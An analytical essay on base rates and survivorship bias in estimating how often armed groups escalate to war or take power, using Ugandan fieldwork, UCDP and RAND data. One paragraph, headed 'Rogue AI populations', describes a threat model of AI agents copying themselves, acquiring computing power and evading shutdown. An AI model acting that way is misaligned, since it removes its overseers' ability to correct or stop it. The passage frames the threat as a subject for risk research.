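# How rarely armed groups grow to threaten states: base rates and survivorship bias

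## What base rates and survivorship bias mean for the study of armed groups

An armed group is an organisation outside the state that uses violence for political or criminal aims, such as a rebel movement, terrorist organisation, street gang, drug cartel or pirate crew. A few have fought their way to power, including the Chinese Communist Party in 1949 and Fidel Castro's 26th of July Movement in Cuba in 1959. Histories of insurgency focus on cases like these, so they come to mind first when people consider what a small armed group might become. Judging how typical they are requires knowing how many of all the groups that take up arms come to threaten a state.

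On any reasonable count, only a small minority of armed groups grow to threaten states, though the share depends heavily on how "threaten" is defined and which list of groups is used. In *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, Rubin and Malone (2024) describe how groups usually begin. A nascent group, a newly formed one that cannot yet sustain large-scale violence, attacks civilians, infrastructure or individual officials, and strikes soldiers only when it gets the chance. Most groups disappear while still at that stage.

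### Base rates and the groups behind them

A base rate is the share of a defined population that reaches a given outcome. We can calculate base rates for armed groups from Rubin and Malone's analysis of 1,198 groups active between 1970 and 2012. They used the Armed Groups Dataset, which Malone compiled to include groups too small for earlier collections. Some groups fought more than one government, so there were 1,274 pairings of a group with a state. The fighting killed at least 25 people in a single year in 260 of these pairings (20.4%), and at least 1,000 in a single year in 78 (6.1%).

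The denominator of an escalation rate is the full population of groups that could have escalated, including those that failed. Here it is the 1,274 pairings. Escalation means crossing a threshold of power or violence, so the rate means little unless the threshold is given.

The estimated rate of escalation to war depends heavily on which groups are counted. Most datasets on rebel groups include a conflict only once it causes 25 deaths in a year. A researcher using only such data would find the same 78 wars among 260 conflicts and report a rate of 30%. That is a good estimate of how often a small war becomes a large one, but it is about five times too high as a forecast for a group that formed last month.

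A forecast also needs a reference class, the set of past cases whose base rate is used to judge a new case. For a dozen gunmen in a border district of a poor country, the class might be every armed group in the world since 1970, rebels in weak states, or groups that formed in that same district. Groups in the narrower classes resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the base rates are less reliable. No formula determines which class to use, but a class is useless for this purpose if groups had to grow to be included, as with insurgencies that have had many books written about them.

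Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted or succeeded while the failures go unseen. It can happen unintentionally because armed groups start in secret, often in places without journalists, and a group that the army destroys in its second month may leave no trace in any archive. In *How Insurgency Begins*, Lewis found that one of the standard conflict datasets included fewer than half of Uganda's rebel groups since 1986.

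Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because they had the result to be explained. Someone who asks why insurgencies win and studies only China, Vietnam and Cuba has done this, even if complete records of failed insurgencies are available. The political scientist Barbara Geddes made a well-known case against the practice in her own discipline.

Researchers can study only successful groups when their question is about those groups. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025), for example, examines how groups in those three countries that later became famous rebels behaved in their first years. It leaves for later research the question of why some groups start major rebellions and others do not, which requires studying the failures too.

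### A worked example

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 armed groups escalated, say by reaching 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Of those 50, 45 (90 per cent) had a safe haven across a foreign border, but so did 760 (80 per cent) of the 950 that did not escalate. A researcher who studied only the 50 could easily overstate the danger of foreign havens.

| | Escalated | Failed | All groups | Share that escalated |
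|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a haven | 45 | 760 | 805 | 5.6% |
| Had no haven | 5 | 190 | 195 | 2.6% |
| All groups | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

The researcher's 90% is the share of escalating groups that had a haven. A government that has just found a new group with a haven needs to know the share of groups with a haven that escalate, which is 45 out of 805, or 5.6%. Among groups without a haven, 5 out of 195 escalated, or 2.6%.

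Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the 90% carries so little information. Before anyone knows about the haven, the odds of escalation are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The news of a haven multiplies those odds by the frequency of havens among escalating groups divided by their frequency among failures:

0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125

The odds become roughly 1 to 17, and the probability rises from 5.0% to 5.6%. A haven is weak evidence because the failures had one nearly as often. The lack of a haven is stronger evidence. 10% of the escalating groups lacked one, compared with 20% of the failures, so learning that a group has none halves the odds.

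Although about 94% of the groups with havens failed, they escalated a little over twice as often as groups without one, and a government able to close a border might reasonably care about that. It would still have to ask whether the havens caused the difference, since groups that were already strong may have found it easier to get one.

Without the failures, the researcher could not even have told whether havens are associated with more or less escalation. In the next table, the 50 successes stay the same and only the number of failed groups with a haven changes.

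| Failures with a haven, out of 950 | Escalation rate with a haven | Escalation rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 32.1% | 0.6% |
| 760 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 855 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 931 | 4.6% | 20.8% |

If 95 of the failed groups had a haven, having one looks like the main reason groups succeed. If 855 had one, it makes no difference, and if 931 did, groups with a haven did worse than those without. A researcher who interviewed every surviving commander of the 50 successful groups could not tell which of these cases was true.

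The bias is harder to notice when records of the failures are only partly missing. Suppose that, of the original 1,000 groups, half of the 190 failures without a haven left no record, perhaps because those groups died fastest. The rate for groups without a haven would then appear to be 5 out of 100, or 5%, and the real difference from the 5.6% rate for groups with a haven would almost disappear. If half of the 760 failures with havens were missing instead, the rate for groups with a haven would appear to be 10.6%, about twice its true value. The overall rate would be too high in both cases, because failures would be missing from the denominator.

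### The ladder of outcomes

"Threatening a state" is too vague to count, but it can be replaced with six outcomes, ordered roughly from least to most serious.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Surviving a year | The group is still active twelve months after it formed |
| 25 battle deaths in a year | Fighting between the group and a government kills at least 25 people in one calendar year |
| 1,000 battle deaths in a year | The same fighting kills at least 1,000 |
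| Holding territory | The group keeps a base or runs an area against the government's will |
| Forcing concessions or capturing institutions | The government gives up something major, or its officials come to serve the group |
| Taking the state | The group replaces the government or, if it is separatist, sets up a state of its own |

A group has state-threatening power if it can do any of the things in the last three rows. The first three rows measure endurance and bloodshed, which are easier to record and may or may not accompany that power.

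The two death tolls are battle-death thresholds from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project whose figures underlie much of the work on civil war. UCDP calls a conflict between a state and an organised opponent "minor" from 25 battle deaths in a calendar year and a "war" from 1,000. The count includes the dead on both sides and civilians killed in the crossfire. It therefore measures how much fighting took place, and a feeble group can reach the lower threshold because an army killed 25 of its members in one operation. If the group massacres civilians, UCDP records those deaths separately, as one-sided violence.

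Timing can determine whether a small conflict enters the data. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, gives the example of a conflict with 30 deaths. It is included if the deaths occur between June and September, but not if they are spread from November to February so that neither calendar year reaches 25. Two rebel groups whose separate conflicts with the same government each kill 20 people are also left out, because each pairing must reach the threshold by itself. A single event can be enough, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was in 1998. Rubin and Malone acknowledge that such thresholds are arbitrary and note that other scholars use 100.

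Studies also need to state a minimum for what counts as holding territory. *Initiating Insurgency*, a study of rebel groups in Uganda, calls a group viable if it keeps a base inside the country for three months with at least 100 troops. That is a sensible test of whether a group has survived its most fragile period, but a forest camp with 100 fighters involves much less territorial control than a province with courts and taxes. Estimates that treat the two as equivalent will disagree simply because their definitions differ.

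UCDP's count of "victories" can mislead anyone studying how often armed groups take the state. UCDP records a victory when either side is defeated, so the count may include many cases in which the government destroyed the rebels. Control of the capital is a more useful marker of taking the state, because UCDP defines the government as whoever controls the capital.

The rate for one outcome cannot be worked out from the rate for another. Every group that reaches 1,000 battle deaths in a year has also reached 25, so the rate for the higher toll can never exceed the rate for the lower one. With the other outcomes, reaching one does not always mean reaching another. A gang can run a neighbourhood for a decade with little open fighting against the police. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, had substantial support from Egypt, Iraq and Libya and attacked targets in many countries,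 but Rubin and Malone class it among the groups that never escalated to civil war.

The measured rate of escalation also depends on how long researchers observe the groups. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* draws on earlier work by Malone to report that about 42% of the groups that went on to fight large-scale civil wars stayed below 25 battle deaths for at least their first year. An analyst who stopped observing after a year would have counted all of them as failures. In Ethiopia, the first deaths in the war over Eritrea came in September 1961, and by Pettersson's account, recorded deaths did not reach 25 in a year until three years later. A rate of escalation should therefore state the period it covers, such as one year or ten.

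### Why criminal groups need a separate test

The ladder suits rebels better than it suits gangs. UCDP's definition of a conflict with a state requires a stated dispute over who governs or over the status of some territory, and drug cartels normally don't state one. When cartels fight each other, UCDP counts the deaths under "non-state conflict", separately from wars between rebels and governments. A cartel could therefore be responsible for thousands of deaths without reaching either battle-death threshold in the data on conflicts with states.

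Money explains most of the difference between rebels and criminal organisations. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* argues that an army able to attack a state repeatedly is expensive, since someone has to train, supply and replace its soldiers. Rebels who want the capital have to pay for such an army. A criminal organisation wants the profits from smuggling or protection, and further military spending would reduce those profits. It needs only enough force to hold its territory against rivals and make raids dangerous for the police. When it fights the state, it usually wants officials to leave its business alone. Its control of an area also tends to rest on deals with local police and soldiers, whom rebels try to drive out. The Colombian state's open war with Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel was an exception to a pattern of bargains and alliances.

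Taking over the state is therefore the wrong measure of success for most criminal groups. By that measure, a cartel that bribes half the judges in a province has failed as completely as a gang that the police broke up in its first month. The outcomes worth measuring for criminal groups are control of territory and, above all, forced concessions and captured institutions. Including gangs when calculating how often armed groups take over the state also lowers the rate by adding groups that never tried.

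This problem persists because observers often cannot tell rebels from criminals at the start. In northern Mozambique, Islamist insurgents spent months carrying out small attacks without claiming credit, and the government at first dismissed the violence as crime. In the years before El Salvador's civil war, observers struggled to tell whether guerrillas, criminals or off-duty officers were behind particular attacks. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* argues that this confusion is common in remote areas, because every new group there has reason to begin with small, anonymous violence. Raids bring in weapons and test the authorities without provoking a full response.

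If observers call a group "rebels" only after it has grown, and remember the small failures as bandits, the escalation rate for rebels will be too high because many of the failures have been left out. Counting every armed group avoids that error but brings in smugglers and gangs with no interest in government. Giving both figures, each with its rule for inclusion, is clumsy but safer than picking one. Datasets also use different rules. ACLED (2023), a project that records individual events of political violence and protest, includes organised criminal violence when it challenges safety, security and territorial control within a state, whether or not the criminals have announced a political aim.

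### Rogue AI populations

The same question has recently come up in artificial intelligence (AI). A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents, or programs that pursue tasks on their own, that run, acquire resources and copy themselves outside anyone's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one could begin with one or a few agents that become able to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) show mathematically that if such agents collaborate, there can be a critical number below which the population dwindles and above which it grows rapidly, though they present the model as a framework for discussion rather than a precise forecast. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, could not check their methods for detecting AI outside human control against real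 incidents, because none had been confirmed. People who want a base rate therefore have to borrow a reference class, and armed groups are an obvious candidate because they too start small, hide, need resources, and face governments that will usually destroy them if they can find them. The comparison appears in the name of "Robot Insurgency", a crisis exercise in which players acted as senior American officials confronting uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's computer networks; Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. If most armed groups stay small, that might be a reason to expect the same of rogue AI. Other arguments rely on a single dramatic precedent, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does with the Chilean coup of 1973, which succeeded.

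## Counting the groups that failed before they were recorded

Estimates of how often armed groups escalate start from lists of groups, most of which researchers compile from news reports of fighting. These lists omit groups that the police broke up before reporters heard of them. Statisticians call this left truncation, which means that a dataset is missing cases that ended before anyone could record them. The gap can be large for armed groups, and researchers have gone back to measure it in a few places.

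### How a group gets into the data

The UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset, which UCDP publishes with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is the most detailed of the standard civil war datasets. In practice, a rebel group's fighting counts as a conflict under UCDP's definition only if the group has a name and a stated political aim, someone reports the fighting, and the reported deaths reach 25 in a calendar year.

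The political scientist Janet Lewis, who interviewed former rebels across Uganda, found that new groups there often did not have a name yet. The coders who compile a dataset can do little with an attack by unnamed men. A new group may also keep its political aim quiet, since announcing a plan to overthrow the government invites the army to respond.

Rebel groups usually start in rural areas, where press coverage is thin. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* reports that over 80% of the groups in Lewis's data on rebels in continental Africa, excluding Somalia, formed in rural areas. The data cover groups that formed between 1997 and 2015. Journalists also miss some of the deaths in the fighting they do cover. *The underreported death toll of wars* combines a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model and concludes that UCDP's totals tend to be too low. A group whose fighting killed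 30 people in a year might be recorded with only 18 deaths and left out of the dataset.

The death threshold probably removes the most groups. Fewer than a quarter of the groups in Lewis's African data carried out an attack in their first year that caused at least 25 recorded battle deaths. Groups that start slowly enter UCDP/PRIO only if they survive their first year and their fighting reaches the threshold in a later one.

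Correlates of War, an older American project, sets a much higher threshold of 1,000 battle deaths among combatants within twelve months. The two thresholds also differ in which deaths they count. Some conflict datasets count only dead fighters, others include civilians, and some add deaths from hunger or disease caused by the war (Our World in Data, 2023).

With a high threshold, even the groups that meet it can enter the record years after they form. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan armed group, formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates its war from 1993. A group that followed the same course but collapsed in 1992 would not be recorded at all.

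### Uganda's sixteen rebel groups

Lewis set out to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since the rebel leader Yoweri Museveni seized power in January 1986. Uganda is an unusually good place to try this because a blanket amnesty for former rebels who renounce violence lets survivors of failed rebellions talk about them without fear of prosecution.

She worked from the records of Uganda's Amnesty Commission and did about 14 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2011. *Initiating Insurgency* reports that she conducted over 230 interviews and collected a complete set of Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002. She spoke to former rebel leaders, to the military and intelligence officers who had hunted them, and to civilians in the places where groups had formed. The range of sources matters because failed commanders have reasons to exaggerate how far they got.

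Larson and Lewis (2014), in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*, counted a group if it had a command structure and had committed, or explicitly planned, at least one act of violence against the Ugandan state, whether or not anyone died. Lewis's study includes the People's Redemption Army, which, according to Lewis, never committed violence in Uganda. Larson and Lewis also checked that each group had its own command structure, and found that no two operated in the same region at the same time.

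These rules produced 16 groups. Four passed Lewis's viability test of three months at a base in Uganda with at least 100 troops: the LRA, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). None of the other twelve held a base on Ugandan soil for more than one or two months before the army destroyed it or drove it across a border, so a somewhat stricter or looser test would give much the same result. Larson and Lewis report that their analysis does not depend on the exact cut-offs.

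The four would have been hard to pick out in advance. The LRA began as a small band with few weapons that tried to win over villagers with songs and friendly conversation, and Lewis writes that it looked similar to the other fifteen. Her explanation for why some groups became viable concerns whether local people kept their secrets, and is separate from the count.

The rebels also had trouble judging their own chances. Most of the former leaders Lewis interviewed had believed they could take the capital, and most of them pointed to Museveni, who began his war with 26 men. Larson and Lewis sum up the sentiment as "If Museveni could do it, why couldn't I?" These leaders were judging their chances by the one rebellion that everyone in the country knew had succeeded.

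Only seven of the 16 groups appear in UCDP/PRIO, and only the LRA appears in Correlates of War. Calculating a success rate for each list also requires knowing which of the four viable groups it includes. The LRA is one of the four. Lewis attributes the omissions from UCDP/PRIO to groups ending quickly, so all four viable groups are very likely among the seven.

| List of Ugandan groups since 1986 | Groups | Viable groups | Share viable |
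|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's reconstruction | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | 4 (inferred) | 57% |
| Correlates of War | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If UCDP/PRIO had missed one of the viable groups, its rate would be three out of seven, or 43%, still well above 25%. Nobody would publish a percentage based on the single case in Correlates of War, but a writer who presents the LRA as a typical Ugandan rebellion is also generalizing from one case.

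One weakness of the 25% figure is that "viable" defines success narrowly. Atwiine (2026) reports in *Over 28,340 Former Insurgents Granted Amnesty Since 2000* that 6,580 members of the West Nile Bank Front have received amnesty, compared with 2,764 from the ADF. Those totals may include people who financed or helped the rebels, so they are a poor guide to the size of either army. Still, the West Nile Bank Front was clearly a substantial organisation, and it counts among the twelve failures because it could not keep a base inside Uganda.

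The Uganda People's Democratic Army is also hard to classify. In *The Fates of African Rebels*, Day (2019) describes it as fighting briefly but intensely until it signed a peace accord and joined ranks with the government. It is not one of Lewis's four, and counting it as a success would put the rate at about 30%.

The sample is also small. If the 16 groups were a random sample from some larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 52%. But they are not a random sample, because they all formed in one weak state that had just come out of a civil war. Lewis limits her argument to weak states, and Douek (2024), in the review *Janet I. Lewis. How Insurgency Begins*, calls this an obvious selection problem because such states are especially vulnerable to rebellion. Uganda is good evidence that standard datasets leave out most failures, but much poorer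 evidence that a quarter of new rebel groups anywhere will become viable.

### Beyond Uganda

Lewis also compiled a list of 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. According to Gjerløw, a researcher at PRIO, only 32% of them (about 27) appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset. The share for Uganda was 44%.

A group that fights a serious war is almost certainly in UCDP/PRIO, so nearly all the missing groups must have stayed small. A rate of escalation to war based only on the recorded groups would therefore be about three times too high for this region.

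The real gap is probably wider. Lewis could not repeat her Ugandan interviews in every country, and *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* notes that her African data, like Malone's global data on armed groups, rely mostly on news media. It adds that both datasets probably undercount groups that committed limited violence and then ended. Rubin and Malone's global escalation rates are based on Malone's data, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

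These omissions have shaped much of what political scientists believe about how civil wars begin. Lewis went through ten leading journals from January 2003 to December 2019 and found 189 articles that used statistics to study the onset, incidence or recurrence of internal conflict. Of these, 147 (78%) took their main measure of conflict from UCDP/PRIO, Correlates of War or one of two datasets compiled by individual scholars. None of the four datasets was designed to record the first phase of a rebellion.

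Leaving out these failed groups does no harm for many questions. A study of how large civil wars end does not need data on a dozen men who were quickly arrested. But an article that uses these data to explain why rebellions start is mostly about why some existing groups reached a certain level of killing. Poverty, for example, might make it easier to found a group or easier for a group to survive its first year, and researchers cannot use the four datasets to separate these effects.

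Historians and area specialists have long known about the groups that failed. Timothy Wickham-Crowley's well-known study of Latin American guerrillas covers only the major movements. According to Larson and Lewis, he explained that most guerrilla movements of the 1960s had died early and left too few traces for close analysis. But readers who treat his cases as the full set will overestimate how often guerrilla movements became major ones.

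### Rebels who looked like bandits

Lewis could find groups that somebody remembered as rebels, but groups that everyone took for criminals are harder to find. There may be many of them if rebels and robbers in remote areas both begin with small, unclaimed attacks, as *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* argues.

The evidence comes mainly from the early years of three famous revolutions. When Mao Zedong's Communists reached the hills between Hunan and Jiangxi in October 1927, they camped at traditional bandit sites, kidnapped landlords and officials for money, and took in many actual bandits. Local officials dismissed their leaders as "bandit chiefs".

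In Cuba, government forces scattered Fidel Castro's expedition soon after it landed in December 1956, leaving him with fewer than 20 men. The rebels relied on a local bandit leader to introduce them to the peasants, burned sugar fields and demanded money. One army commander told journalists that only a band of outlaws was left in the mountains, and the special troops hunting Castro withdrew.

Southern Vietnam is the most useful of the three for counting. In 1945 the communist Việt Minh had only about 200 members in the region, and the Bình Xuyên, a loose coalition of river pirates, had 200 to 300. Both groups hid from the French in similar terrain, lived by small raids, and sometimes worked together. After the French returned in 1945, the pirates joined the Việt Minh's resistance. In June 1948 the Bình Xuyên made a deal with the French and turned to running Saigon's rackets, while the Việt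 Minh built an army that could fight large offensives.

A researcher listing rebel groups in 1945 would have had no good way to decide whether to include the Bình Xuyên. Leaving it out means using knowledge of what it became, but if it is included, the river pirates of the next province probably belong on the list too. China in the 1920s had bandit gangs of a few dozen to a few hundred men all over the countryside. Counting such groups could make the denominator many times larger.

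The paper cannot show how large this hidden group of failures is. Its three main cases and the twelve shorter ones in its supplement are rebellions that people later recognised. They show that a major rebellion can look like banditry at first, but not how many bandit gangs were failed rebellions. Omitting these failures could still have a large effect on a rate. If Uganda had also had 16 failed bands that meant to overthrow Museveni but that local people remembered as cattle thieves, Lewis's 25% would fall to 12.5%.

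In some cases, there may be no right way to classify a new armed group. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* conjectures that founders of such groups commonly have both private and political goals and can imagine several outcomes. Whether such a group is a rebellion may depend on what happens to it in the next two years. Counting every armed band avoids the need to classify them, but it takes far more local knowledge than most countries' records provide.

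### Groups that never form

Some would-be rebels give up before they recruit anyone because they expect the police to find them. Lewis (2012), in *How Rebellion Begins*, argued that domestic intelligence services deter new groups in this way, again using Uganda as her main example. According to Merriman's *Kinship and insurgency*, Lewis said in a February 2020 talk that no rebel groups were then operating in the country. She credited Museveni's network of civilian informants, which has a security representative in every village, and added that Uganda had become a very repressive place.

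The evidence for deterrence can only be indirect, because nobody can list the groups that did not form. Uganda changed in other ways between 1986 and 2020, and some potential rebels may have found better alternatives to fighting. But deterrence is plausible, and it makes comparisons between countries easy to misread.

Suppose 20 groups form in a country with few informants, and two of them escalate to war. In a neighbouring country with an informant in every village, only three groups form, and one escalates. The escalation rate is 10% in the first country and 33% in the second, yet the second has had half as many wars. Anyone who judged the two governments by their escalation rates would conclude that the informants had made things worse.

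This could happen in practice, because the groups that still form under close surveillance are unlikely to be average. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* predicts that rebellions in stronger states will be rarer, but better organised from the start and quicker to reach large-scale violence. It compares two wars in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The rebellion of the 1970s began with several years of small attacks in a remote area with a long history of banditry. By 2020 the state was watching the region much more closely, and the war that broke out that year grew very quickly. One side was an organised Tigrayan faction of the former national military. Two wars are weak evidence, and the paper leaves a proper test to later research.

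Whether deterred groups belong in the denominator depends on the question. An official who has just learned of a new group wants to know what happens to groups that form, so deterred groups are irrelevant. Someone asking how often a population with serious grievances produces a dangerous rebellion does need to count them, or at least to know how many people considered rebelling. A rate per country per year is easier to defend for this question than a rate per group, because it does not require counting abandoned plans.

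### Counting the same rebels twice

The errors described so far all leave out failed groups, which makes escalation look too common. A count can also include too many groups. Day searched Ugandan newspapers from 1986 to 2002 and found almost fifty armed groups. Some were what he calls "briefcase rebels", who existed in name only and surfaced briefly to talk to the press. Such a group can get into a newspaper more easily than a real one with 60 armed men in a swamp.

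The Amnesty Commission's figures give another total, 30 groups. Atwiine reports that four were large and that 2,140 people came from the 26 smaller ones, an average of about 82 each. Lewis counts four viable groups, and the share they represent depends heavily on which total is used.

| Source of the list | Groups | Share viable, if four were |
|---|---|---|
| Ugandan newspapers, 1986 to 2002 | almost 50 | about 8% |
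| Amnesty Commission | 30 | 13% |
| Lewis's reconstruction | 16 | 25% |

Lower counts are not necessarily more accurate. Lewis had newspapers from the same years as Day but counted about a third as many groups, presumably because her rules required a command structure and at least a plan of attack. Day says that many of the groups in his longer list were real and violent, so some of the difference may come from stricter definitions rather than from removing groups that never existed. Uganda's true number of rebel groups is probably at least 16 and well short of 50.

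Secret organisations are easy to count more than once because they change names and divide themselves into cells so that one arrest does not expose the rest. If police files describe five cells of one movement as five groups, and four collapse while the fifth grows into an army, an analyst will record one success in five attempts instead of one in one. Datasets can also undercount attempts. The name Việt Minh covered a northern and a southern insurgency that operated entirely independently until 1945, so a single entry would combine two separate attempts.

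Larson and Lewis's test of a separate command structure is a sensible way to decide what counts as a distinct group, but it requires inside knowledge and does not settle how to count a group that grows out of another. Day recounts that the Ugandan army thoroughly beat three small groups, the National Army for the Liberation of Uganda, the Uganda Muslim Liberation Army and the National Democratic Army. Their remnants became the core of the ADF, which fought for a decade. That could be three failures followed by a success, or a single movement that lost several times before it established itself. A government facing a newly formed group should count them separately, but one that has just scattered a group and wants to know whether the danger is over would do better to count them together.

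## Measuring how many rebel groups reached civil war and how many won

Lewis spent about 14 months in the field to find Uganda's sixteen rebel groups, and nobody has done the same for the whole world. The nearest substitute is Malone's Armed Groups Dataset, which lists 1,343 groups active between 1970 and 2012. It supports a decent estimate of how many recorded groups reached a civil war, but estimating how many won requires other data, which count different things. Combining these sources suggests that about 2% of recorded groups won control of a state, though 1% or 4% would also be defensible.

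### What the Armed Groups Dataset counts

Malone defines armed groups broadly. According to the *Jihadist Leaders Dataset Codebook*, a guide to another dataset that draws on Malone's work, the definition includes militias, violent political parties and small terrorist organisations as well as rebels, and sets no minimum for deaths or territory. Malone compiled the entries mostly from news reports. They include details such as who the first members were, whether the group split from an older one and whether it had a political wing. According to *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?*, about 27% of the groups drew their first members from nonviolent parties, religious or labour organisations, or student groups.

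Each entry pairs a group with a state it fought, and the 1,343 groups form 1,432 pairings. Malone included groups below the usual violence thresholds so that researchers could compare campaigns that became civil wars with those that did not. A dataset with a 25-death minimum would leave out, among others, 159 pairings in which the group had a foreign government's support but never fought a civil war.

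Rubin and Malone calculated the escalation rates of 20.4% and 6.1% from 1,274 of the pairings. They excluded groups that attacked only outside the territory of the government they opposed, for example at its embassies, because the dataset lacked key information on them. That was reasonable for a study of civil war, but a rate for all armed groups should include them. If none of them escalated, including them would lower the rates slightly.

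| Highest level reached | Pairings | Share of the 1,274 studied | Share of all 1,432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 battle deaths in a year | 260 | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| At least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 78 | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Some of the groups that remain were never likely to fight a war. Rubin and Malone give the example of the Earth Liberation Front, an environmental group. Their findings held when they removed groups with purely environmental or anarchist aims, but the escalation rate would be higher than 6.1% if it covered only groups that wanted to overthrow a government.

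The dataset has one entry for each pairing's whole history and does not record when the violence grew. The 20.4% is the share that passed 25 deaths in a year at any time up to 2012. It combines groups that had four decades to reach that threshold with groups that had one or two years.

Other definitions would produce very different denominators. *Introducing the Anatomy of Resistance Campaigns (ARC) dataset* (Butcher, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,426 organisations that took part in violent or nonviolent campaigns for sweeping political change in Africa between 1990 and 2015. That is more than Malone found worldwide in 43 years, largely because the African list includes peaceful organisations. Predicting which opposition movements will start a war would require a list like ARC's, but Malone's is the better starting point for assessing a group that is already armed.

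### How civil wars end

UCDP has a separate dataset on how conflicts end, covering 1946 to 2019. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) lists six possible outcomes: a peace agreement, a ceasefire, a government victory, a rebel victory, "low activity", and the disappearance of one of the parties. A conflict ends when a year passes with fewer than 25 battle deaths. If the same sides later reach that threshold again, the fighting counts as a new episode.

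"Low activity" can mean that the army has all but beaten the rebels, or that the rebels are reorganising, exploring negotiations or fighting one another. Kreutz gives the example of the Algerian rebel group GIA. UCDP records its conflict as ending through low activity in 2003, but the group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005. By 2010 its remaining members had joined al-Qaeda's North African branch, which was still fighting.

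Vision of Humanity's *The rise of endless wars* reports that low activity accounted for around 20% of conflict endings in the 1970s and nearly 70% in the 2010s. According to the 2024 Global Peace Index, an annual report from the same publisher, decisive victories fell from 49% to 9% of endings over the same period, and peace agreements from 23% to 4%. The victories include those won by governments, so rebels won at most 9% of the conflicts that ended in the 2010s, and almost certainly fewer.

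The faded conflicts should not all be counted as rebel defeats, because some later resumed. Kreutz (2010), in *How and When Armed Conflicts End*, estimated that the odds of a relapse in any given year were about a quarter as high after a government victory as after a conflict that stopped without a victory, an agreement or a ceasefire. The estimate for rebel victories was too uncertain to show a difference. United Nations University researchers found that 60% of conflicts in the early 2000s relapsed within five years.

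Older studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, report rebel victories separately. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010) covers 89 insurgencies since the Second World War. Governments won 28 and lost 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going. The insurgents therefore won 29% of all 89 cases, or 36% of the 73 that had finished.

Insurgents appear more successful in a later RAND study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), in which Christopher Paul and colleagues examined insurgencies that had ended by 2010. Governments lost 31 of the 59 core cases (53%). In an earlier study of 30 recent insurgencies by some of the same researchers, governments lost 22 (73%). Neither study had a "mixed" category, and the researchers counted each mixed outcome as a win for whichever side had come off better, so some of the government "losses" were settlements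 that favoured the rebels.

| Data | Denominator | Government won | Rebels won | Settled or mixed | Faded or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Peace Index, 1970s | Conflicts that ended in the decade | 49% for both sides together | | 23% (peace agreements) | about 20% |
| Global Peace Index, 2010s | Conflicts that ended in the decade | 9% for both sides together | | 4% (peace agreements) | nearly 70% |
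| *How Insurgencies End* | 89 insurgencies | 31% | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| *Paths to Victory* | 59 finished insurgencies | 47% | 53% | Assigned to a side | Excluded |

The Global Peace Index rows do not add up to 100%, partly because they leave out ceasefires.

RAND's rates are much higher mainly because the two lists include different conflicts. Most of RAND's 89 insurgencies come from an academic list of civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people in total. UCDP's endings include many short, small conflicts, and a single war that stops and restarts can account for several of them. If a rebel group fades out three times and takes power on its fourth attempt, counting by episode gives it a 25% success rate.

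RAND also included conflicts as far back as 1945, among them the wars against European colonial rule. Colonial governments could withdraw, and several did, but most armed groups since 1970 have faced governments that were fighting for their own capitals and had no such option.

### A rough chance of taking the state

The table starts with 1,000 recorded pairings of a group and a state, then applies Rubin and Malone's escalation rates, followed by RAND's figure for finished insurgencies.

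| Step | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | | 1,000 |
| Reaches 25 battle deaths in a year | 20.4% | 204 |
| Reaches 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 30% of those | 61 |
| Wins | 36% of those | 22 |

The result is 2.2%, or about one recorded group in 45. The first two steps use the same data, so they can be combined properly. The last step uses a figure from other data, and different choices at that step change the result considerably.

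RAND's list required a conflict to have killed 1,000 people in total, whereas the 61 groups in the table fought in conflicts that killed 1,000 in a single year. Some smaller wars would therefore have made RAND's list, so the 36% should apply to more than 61 groups. Applying it to all 204 would give 7.3%, which is surely too high, because many of those conflicts were far too small to qualify.

The UCDP data give lower estimates. In the 2010s, at most 9% of conflicts ended in a rebel victory. At that rate, at most 18 of the 204 groups would win, or 1.8% of all groups. The 1970s rate gives a ceiling of 10%. Both ceilings are loose because they count every government victory as a rebel victory, but they show that the estimate depends at least as much on the decade as on the dataset.

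Counting known victories is a useful check because it doesn't require joining datasets. Between 1970 and 2012, rebels took power in Cambodia (1975), Nicaragua (1979), Chad (1982 and 1990), Uganda (1986), Ethiopia (1991), Rwanda (1994), Afghanistan (1996), Zaire (1997), the Central African Republic (2003) and Libya (2011). In 1991, Eritrea's rebels also won the territory that became a separate state. These twelve victories would be 0.9% of the 1,274 pairings. The list is incomplete, and doubling it would bring the share to 1.9%.

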